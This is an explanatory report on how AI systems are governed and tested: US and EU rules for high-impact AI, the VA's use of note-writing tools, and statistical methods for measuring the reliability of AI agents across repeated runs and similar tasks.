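The US rule is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It binds federal agencies, whereas the UK's AI Playbook is only guidance. The memo doesn't cover national security systems, and it gives the public no new rights. Friedler's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

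### What a high-impact use needs

The memo defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection and federal hiring. An official can decide that a use in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition, but must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

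The memo's seven minimum practices are required only for high-impact uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) applies them to its note-taking tool, Ambient AI Scribe, according to the VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). That review contains no test results for the scribe, so the examples of suitable evidence in the last column below are invented.

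| Practice | What the agency must do | Evidence the VA could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Experts compare 500 drafts with the recordings |
| Impact assessment | Describe the purpose, data, costs and effects on people, then have someone sign to accept the risk | A comparison with notes that clinicians write themselves |
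| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use | A monthly random sample of signed notes |
| Training | Make sure operators can interpret the output and manage its risks | A test in which clinicians look for planted errors |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Software that keeps unapproved drafts out of the record |
| Appeals | Offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | A way for veterans to have a note corrected |
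| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | A button for reporting a bad draft |

An agency that rents a model can test it by sending it questions, or it can give the supplier test data and ask for the results. The second option is weaker because the supplier benefits from a good score. An independent reviewer must also check the impact assessment, but this can be a colleague who took no part in developing the system.

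The assessment has to compare the tool with the agency's existing process. The VA's finding that scribes write worse notes than clinicians is relevant to that comparison, but under the memo it doesn't rule out using one. An official can weigh the worse notes against the time saved and accept the risk.

The earlier evaluation of nearly 13,000 sentences found hallucinations in 1.5% of them, and the inspector general notes that 44% of those errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the VA's scribe had the same error rates and its errors were independent, about one in eight 20-sentence drafts would contain at least one of these serious errors. Under the memo, the VA could either approve or reject the scribe on that evidence.

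### The same task without the tests

VA clinicians also draft notes with two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The inspector general examined 135 prompts that staff had shared and found that 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. But the VA didn't class either chatbot as high-impact, so it didn't apply the minimum practices. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspector general rejected the comparison because chatbots generate new text, which can go into a patient's record.

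The VA also had no good way to learn whether the chatbots had caused harm. Its patient safety reporting system had no category for AI, and it could not identify AI-written notes. The inspector general searched the safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI, but these gaps make that weak evidence of safety. The VA has agreed to write guidance by April 2027 on testing and monitoring chatbots in clinical work.

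The public inventory of federal AI probably won't show such uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in a consolidated form instead of listing every use. An entry for Copilot Chat may not show whether staff use it to edit emails or to write medical notes.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices to high-impact uses. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

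One of the two main exceptions covers pilots. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB doesn't define "limited". GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* describes the VA's scribe as a pilot with about 4,000 users, while NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months.

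The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results in April. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The VA filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not yet posted updates.

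Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test them. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The new classifications may be correct.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the review wasn't required because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact.

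### When a person makes the final decision

US federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Of these, 12% were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies exempted another 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact, or about one for every four high-impact uses. They often did so because the AI was not "a principal basis" for the decision it was used in.

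The Small Business Administration (SBA) is piloting a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers said the tool was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed and also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA accepted the recommendation to create one.

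In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data and reasoning has their own justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, objects that an AI summary or recommendation can still strongly affect who gets the job.

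OPM's argument works only if the official reviews the evidence independently. A recruiter with 300 applications may read only the 20 that the AI ranked highest. The agency could test this by measuring how often recruiters reject a bad recommendation, but the exemption removes the requirement to test. Staff may also lack the time to review the evidence, according to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

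Under OMB's memo, an AI use can count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That test would cover more tools and give agencies more work, but they wouldn't have to guess how much a recruiter relied on a score.

### What the EU AI Act requires

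The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or commissions a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs outside certification, such as some medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list in the Act that includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum claims.

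A listed system can be exempt from the EU's high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a tool that scores job applicants on their personal characteristics is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every score. In a US agency, a similar tool generally wouldn't be subject to the minimum practices if the agency followed OPM's advice.

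Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- identify its risks, reduce them and test the result
- check that the data used for training and testing are suitable
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- give deployers instructions that state its accuracy
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
- carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements

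For most uses on the list, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to confirm the results.

The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with enough authority, and monitor the system. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

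Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm and in what way, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It doesn't have to include measured error rates for the system or its reviewers. The organisation must then report the results to the authorities.

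These duties are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, deferred them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. Systems already on the market will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

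### How much evidence is enough?

Unlike OMB's memo in the US, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. Providers must therefore choose the pass mark before they see the score.

However, the Act lets the provider set the threshold. Suppose a provider wants 95% confidence that its hiring tool wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of qualified applicants. It would need to test the tool on 59 qualified applicants without a wrongful rejection. If it set the limit at 20%, 14 would be enough. Regulators could challenge the looser limit as inappropriate, but the Act doesn't specify what limit would be appropriate. The technical standards may eventually help them decide.

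| | Who has to test before use? | Must they set a threshold first? | Minimum score or sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | The agency | No | None |
| EU AI Act | The provider | Yes | None |

The provider's test also leaves out the employer's recruiters, who are part of the configuration. The US memo requires the agency itself to do the testing, and the agency can include its own staff.

A VA tool that helps fill in forms about veterans' toxic exposure shows why an accuracy score needs a threshold. The VA says the tool is 98.12% accurate and has helped with more than 181,000 forms, according to Air Force Times. If that means 98.12% of the forms were correct, about 3,400 contained a mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes were and how many of them staff corrected. The memo sets no limit on errors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal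 agencies for Congress, recommends setting thresholds for when to fix or retire a system.

Two voluntary documents leave organisations to decide how much risk to accept. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to measure performance in conditions like those of the real use and then decide whether to go ahead, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment. It advises organisations to set thresholds for sensitive uses, but these determine which uses need closer scrutiny, not how many errors are acceptable.

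Regulators could require every organisation to publish its own error limit and sample size before testing, which would let outsiders challenge a weak standard before anyone relies on the tool. A single limit for every use would make little sense, because a hiring mistake does a different kind of harm from a drug dosing mistake.

### Turning concerns into measurements

An organisation has to know what to measure before it can set a threshold. Holmes and colleagues propose a method for deciding this, called context specification. A team first interviews the people who will choose, use or be affected by the system, and reads policies and incident logs. It then groups their concerns into constructs, which are clearly defined properties, behaviours or outcomes. Finally, it works out how the AI could cause each outcome and what evidence would reveal it. The team records all this in a "Context Brief".

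Their hiring example describes a hypothetical, publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is recruiting rail operations controllers. As well as a ranking of applicants, the operator wants a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about them. The first two columns below come from the example, and the third adds possible measures.

| Concern | Construct | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
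| Does the tool save time or create rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per vacancy with and without the tool |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often recruiters reject an unsuitable applicant planted at the top of the list |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Whether records show who made each decision and why |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified people from different groups |

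The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people work. The operator could check the ranking against experts' choices without involving recruiters, but it has to observe recruiters to learn whether they trust the ranking too much under time pressure.

Holmes and colleagues suggest measuring how often recruiters override the ranking. A low rate could mean that the ranking is good or that recruiters accept it uncritically. Planting unsuitable applicants in a trial would help show which. If recruiters rejected 12 of 20, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%. The operator would need to plant more applicants to learn much about its recruiters.

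Context specification does not provide the final metrics or thresholds. It also needs reliable internal documents and staff who can run good interviews, which many organisations lack. Holmes and colleagues have not yet shown how it works in a real organisation with a limited budget, or whether two teams studying the same tool would choose to measure the same things.

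## Running the same task many times

The US memo and the EU AI Act set no minimum sample size, so an organisation can test a system by giving it each task once. This is risky because the same configuration can get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The landlord's assistant might draft a reply agreeing to repair a cracked window, then draft a refusal the next day from the same email and policies. Running the same task repeatedly with the same configuration measures how often this happens.

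### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Most systems then choose a token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the assistant has written "We will" and the model gives "repair" a probability of 60% and "not" 40%, two runs can diverge at that word, and the rest of each draft will build on the word chosen.

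At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, but its output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On most machines, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may give identical results for identical batches, but a customer's request can land in a different batch each time.

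*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these tiny differences had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain. The effect on test scores can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at a temperature of zero.

Many of the differences are harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that in a controlled process, differences between runs matter only if they affect the process. The landlord should therefore compare the decisions, dates and amounts in repeated drafts, and ignore the wording.

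### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose two AI agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always passes eight and always fails the other two. Agent B passes each task 80% of the time. If each attempts every task once, A passes eight and B passes eight on average, so their scores may well be identical.

Pass^k separates them. If an agent passes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it passes k attempts in a row with probability p × p × … × p, or p^k. The score for the whole test is the average over the tasks:

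pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

For Agent A, p is 1 on eight tasks and 0 on two, so pass^4 is 80%. For Agent B it is 0.8^4, or 41%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose another measure, outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. For example, if an airline's agent approves the same refund request on three of five attempts, the task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

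| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Passes all four attempts (pass^4) | 80% | 41% |
| Passes at least one of four (pass@4) | 80% | 99.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent A is easier to govern if the organisation can tell in advance which tasks it fails. Suppose the ten tasks are ten kinds of email, and A always mishandles those about shared ownership and those about adaptations for disabled tenants. The landlord can send both kinds straight to officers and use A for the rest. It can't do this with B, which gets every kind of email wrong one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues also prefer consistent failures, because developers can find and fix them.

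If the landlord doesn't spot the pattern, though, A is worse for some tenants. Every request for an adaptation produces a bad draft, even if the tenant writes in again, whereas B's errors are spread across all tenants. B is also the better choice when checking takes little effort and failed attempts do no harm, as with code that has to pass automatic tests. B will almost certainly succeed within four attempts, while A will never solve its two hard tasks.

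Neither pass^k nor outcome consistency replaces average accuracy. If the ten kinds of email are equally common, both agents will write about 200 bad drafts for every 1,000 emails.

An organisation could even raise B's pass^4 without making it more accurate. Some recent serving software would make B give the same answer to the same email every time, whatever else is in the batch. B would then get about eight of the ten test emails right every time and the other two wrong every time, so its pass^4 would rise from 41% to about 80%. Tenants would get just as many bad drafts, because a new email worded slightly differently could still get a different answer.

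### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer service test that introduced the measure, gives a formula for this. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, there are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those attempts, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. The estimate for the task is the share that contain only successes:

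estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Testers then average the estimates over all tasks. They need at least k attempts at each task, and more attempts give a steadier estimate.

Suppose Agent B passes a task on four of five attempts. There are five ways to choose four of those attempts, and only one leaves out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20%. This is below B's true figure of 41%, but the estimate is correct on average. B will pass all five attempts 33% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%, and exactly four 41% of the time, which gives 20%. With fewer successes the estimate is zero. The average is therefore 0.33 × 100% + 0.41 × 20%, or 41%.

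Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives too high an estimate for B, 52% on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows the same effect in a test where models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 attempts on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its published pass^20 is 11.75% because a version of this calculation was used, which gives partial credit to tasks that the model failed once or twice.

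A few runs give only a rough estimate of the assistant's success rate on any one task. If it handles the same email correctly in five out of five runs, its true success rate on that email could still be as low as 55%, by the formula for error-free trials.

Repeating emails instead of testing new ones can make the landlord's estimate less precise, depending on how the assistant fails. If the assistant gets 80% of 100 different emails right, the standard error is four percentage points. With 20 emails run five times each, the standard error is nine points if the same emails fail every time, as with A, and still four if the failures are random, as with B. The landlord should therefore repeat only enough emails to measure consistency.

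### The old τ-bench result

In *τ-bench*, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records such as bookings or orders. A 2024 result made the gap between passing a task once and passing it repeatedly widely known. GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of passing each task and its attempts were independent, its pass^8 would be 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The real figure was far higher because some tasks were much easier than others. For instance, if the model always passed a quarter of the tasks and passed the rest 48% of the time, its average would be 61% and its pass^8 would be 25%, even if attempts at the same task were independent.

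The model is long out of date, but the arithmetic still matters to anyone approving a use. An average success rate of 61% is compatible with a pass^8 from about 2% to 61%, so an organisation has to run each task repeatedly to find its own system's pass^8.

### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using twelve metrics in four dimensions.

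| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
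| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web research and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it.

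Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability improved at different rates. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real accuracy. But agents that could solve a task still often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different order each time, which makes their work harder to audit. Most handled broken tools well, yet some became less accurate when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

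Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. The formula for outcome consistency may also explain part of the difference, because a model's score can fall as it becomes more capable. A small model that fails a task five times out of five scores a perfect 1, while a larger model that passes three times out of five scores 0.04.

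Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because runs sometimes agree by luck. Agent B's true outcome consistency is 0.36, but it would score 0.49 on average, and even a coin toss would score 0.2.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harms are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, if an agent scores 0.70 on those three dimensions and breaks a rule with serious consequences in one task out of 100, its safety score is 0.99. Including safety would raise its overall score to 0.77. The researchers treat safety as a separate constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset poor safety.

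The study covers only two tests and one arrangement of tools for each. With 26 airline tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Another limitation is that a language model judged the safety violations. Readers found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper, so anyone quoting those figures should use the published version.

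Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a highly capable model's reliability needs separate measurement unless the model is never wrong, and they consider such a model a distant prospect for realistic work.

### The newest models often repeat their mistakes

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered each question six times.

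| Model | One attempt | All four attempts | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 83.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is very close to Agent A. Nearly all of its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time, so running it again would barely help. The two weakest models have many failures that occur on some runs but not others. The gap grows when a model must also pass close variants of each question. The top five models average 85.8% on this stricter test.

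These scores don't predict error rates in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But they partly support the objection that capability brings reliability. More capable models from the same company generally did better on pass^k, the strictest measure, although Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored below the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding about smaller models, because failing every time doesn't raise a model's pass^k score.

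Models were less consistent on longer tasks. In the test of 507 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20 (the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts), at only 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single attempt, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. A company might reasonably choose Kimi-K3 if it can check every result automatically, but would do better with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra if it has to act on the first result.

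### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Researchers usually repeat their runs close together, so the facts and the software stay much the same. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, instead asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The audit included five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

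Fact checkers graded the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, including one that stopped answering coherently.

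In an earlier trial, some answers changed when the questions were repeated. From February, Full Fact (2026) asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its own fact checks, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in five months. Every model that had wrongly described a fake photograph of a Ryanair window as real gave the correct answer the second time. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth as real. Grok's second answer withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

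Google objected that the trial had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection is fair, because the website is a different configuration. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors. By then the chatbot could have found fact checks published since Full Fact first asked, so Google's result doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier.

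An approval based on one test date covers only that day's facts and software. Running every question 20 times in an afternoon would measure the model's randomness, but not the effect of a new rule or a supplier's update. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, testing on a single date has a 10% chance of catching the problem, while testing on ten randomly chosen dates has a 65% chance.

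Testing on random dates is less useful for finding errors that begin with a known change. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot took place in October, so it couldn't show how well the chatbot would handle the new tax and benefit rates the following April. The organisation should test again just after such a change. It also has to update the reference answers, because a chatbot can be consistent while still giving last year's rate.

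After a software update, the landlord can compare the old and new versions on the same emails. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves, then tests whether more tasks have moved between these groups in one direction than the other. Suppose the landlord runs 100 emails five times on each version. The new version fails at least once on 12 emails that the old one always got right, and is always right on three that the old one sometimes got wrong. The average score might barely have changed, but if the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time.

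Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, but no direct evidence about how it would answer other questions.

### Errors that look like consistency

An agent that fails a task every time has an outcome consistency of 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash attempted one group of 18 tasks three times each and never got any of them completely right. Its scores varied between attempts, but the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time were both zero. The agent would seem dependable if judged only by the gap between those two shares.

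Such errors are especially likely when a model misinterprets the question or relies on the wrong source. Full Fact found that several chatbots described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A tester in England could ask one of these chatbots about English rules every day, get correct answers, and never discover that it would misinform a tenant in Scotland.

Taking a majority vote among several runs doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant gets an email right 80% of the time, the majority of five drafts will be right 94% of the time. But if it gets an email right only 40% of the time, and its wrong drafts all make the same mistake, the majority will be right 32% of the time. If it makes the same mistake every time, all five drafts will agree on the wrong answer.

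Comparing answers with a second model may not help either. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of their 18 models failed the same question in a group of four closely related questions on spatial reasoning. If several of them gave the same wrong answer, an organisation that treated agreement between models as proof would have accepted that answer.

The landlord can find a repeated error only by comparing the drafts with an independent correct answer, and the reference set may contain the same mistake. If the landlord's experts wrote the reference answers from an outdated repairs policy that the assistant also searches, every draft could pass on every run while tenants are refused repairs they are entitled to.

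## Whether results carry over to similar tasks

Suppose the landlord's assistant has passed its tests on repair emails, and the arrears team now wants it to draft letters about unpaid rent without paying for new tests. The team can rely on the repair results only if the two tasks are comparable, meaning similar enough that a result on one is evidence about the other.

### What has to match

| | Repair emails (tested) | Arrears letters (proposed) |
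|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A description of one fault | Months of payments, dates and part-payments |
| Cost of an error | Usually a late repair | A threat of eviction to someone who has paid |
| Configuration | Searches the repairs policy | Also reads the rent accounts |
| Users | Tenants who want a reply | Tenants who may be too frightened to reply |
| Review | An officer can spot most errors by reading | An officer has to recalculate the balance |

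A difference in how much harm errors cause doesn't change the measured error rate, but it can change the decision. If the assistant gets 6% of drafts wrong in both jobs, that might be acceptable for repairs but far too high for threats of eviction. The other differences can change the error rate or the share of errors that reach tenants.

If the tasks differ only in their mix of inputs, the landlord can sometimes adjust the old result. Suppose the assistant handles 95% of simple emails correctly and 65% of disputed ones. It would score 89% on a test with 20% disputes, but only 74% in a team where 70% of emails are disputes. The landlord can calculate the second figure without new tests, as long as it recorded separate scores for simple and disputed emails and disputes are about equally hard in both teams.

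A change of model is harder to adjust for. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, run by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a live application in the past year, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. The survey didn't measure how test scores changed, but fewer companies would have needed that much work if new models behaved much like old ones.

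Changing how a system divides up the work can matter as much as changing the model. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) tested the same small model in two arrangements on 32 invented financial cases. In one, a single AI agent made each decision, while in the other, ten agents passed reports along a chain to a final decision-maker. With the temperature at zero, each arrangement made the same decisions every time it was run, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

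### More runs do not replace more tasks

Even if everything in the table matches, the landlord has tested only some of the emails it could receive. Suppose there are two-thirds of emails that the assistant always gets right, and it gets each of the rest right 40% of the time. Its average success rate is then 80%.

The result of a single run then has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Half of this comes from differences between emails and half from differences between runs on the same email. If the landlord tests T emails R times each, the standard error of the average is:

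standard error = √((between-task variance + within-task variance / R) / T)

Repeating an email reduces only the second part of the variance. A new email reduces both.

| Test | Runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 emails, once each | 20 | 8.9 points |
| 20 emails, ten times each | 200 | 6.6 points |
| 20 emails, any number of times | Unlimited | Never below 6.3 points |
| 200 emails, once each | 200 | 2.8 points |

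The right standard error also depends on what the landlord wants to know. NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) from accuracy on the wider set of tasks that the benchmark should represent. The landlord can ignore the differences between emails if it only wants to know how the assistant does on the 20 test emails. Ten runs of each email give a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of about 76% to 84%. For the wider set of emails, the same 200 results give an interval of about 67% to 93%.

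The narrower interval is right for checking whether an update has broken something on those 20 emails. An approval is about future emails, so it needs the wider one. The landlord can calculate the standard error for the wider interval without special software by averaging the runs for each email, finding the standard deviation of those averages and dividing it by the square root of the number of emails. Even this interval assumes that the test emails are a random sample of the wider set.

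Some published tests have many runs on few tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on companies' private code, with ten tasks, eight configurations and 640 scored runs, or 80 for each configuration. Fable 5.1, the leading model, solved 38.8%. The standard error would be 5.4 points if the 80 runs were on 80 different tasks, but with only ten tasks it is about 11.6 points if half of the variance is between tasks. Comparisons between models on the same ten tasks can be more precise, because a hard task may lower every model's score. But a company learns very little from the 38.8% about how often Fable 5.1 would solve its own engineers' tasks.

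Repeating tasks can still be worthwhile when new ones are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is:

R = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (within-task variance / between-task variance))

If an expert charges £40 to write each reference answer and each run costs £2.50 to produce and grade, the landlord should run each email four times. A £5,000 budget would then cover 100 emails and give a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 points for 117 emails run once each and 3.4 points for 76 emails run ten times each. The exact number of runs therefore matters little here, provided the landlord doesn't spend most of the budget on repeat runs of a few emails.

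### Perfect consistency can hide a useless system

Repeated runs also can't reveal that a system gives every case the same answer. This is one of the main findings of Han's study of what a bank must keep to explain an AI agent's decision months later. Han distinguishes four kinds of reproducibility.

| Kind | Question | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Current outcome | Does today's system make the same decision every time? | A small model at a temperature of zero did so in all 32 invented cases |
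| Historical outcome | Does today's system make the decision on record? | With the third of four Claude Opus releases, agreement with the first fell to 29 of 32 cases |
| Process | Do the same numbers and recommendations appear at each step? | A single agent managed this in 8 of 32 cases, and chains of agents in none |
| Exact record | Is every word the same? | Never, unless the temperature was set to zero |

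The process result partly reflects the measure, because a longer chain has more steps that all have to match.

Current and historical outcomes can differ even without a language model. Han trained a simple statistical model on real applications for home-equity credit, then trained it again with a third more data. Each version always made the same decision when given the same application, and the two ranked applicants by risk almost equally well. But they made different decisions on 23 of 1,937 applications that neither had seen in training. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the cut-off of 0.55, so a denial became a referral to a person. A bank that had kept only the newer version couldn't use it to reproduce or explain that denial.

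For the last of the four studies, Han chose 32 of those real applications. The first version of the statistical model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. A small language model, acting alone at a temperature of zero, then decided each application five times. It approved all 32 applicants every time and repeated its wording exactly, so it scored perfectly for both current outcomes and exact records.

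Suppose the bank tests such a system on one applicant who deserves approval. A good system approves this person every time, but so does a system that approves everybody. Han proves that measures of agreement between runs of a single case can't distinguish these two systems unless the tester compares the decision with a known correct answer. Without one, the bank needs at least two cases that call for different decisions.

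Han therefore adds a check called verdict differentiation. For each family of cases, such as credit applications, it takes the system's most common decision on each case and measures how evenly those decisions spread over the options:

differentiation = −Σ q log q / log L

Here q is the share of cases that receive a given decision, and L is the number of possible decisions. The score is 0 if every case gets the same decision and 1 if the decisions are evenly spread. Han averages the scores when there are several families.

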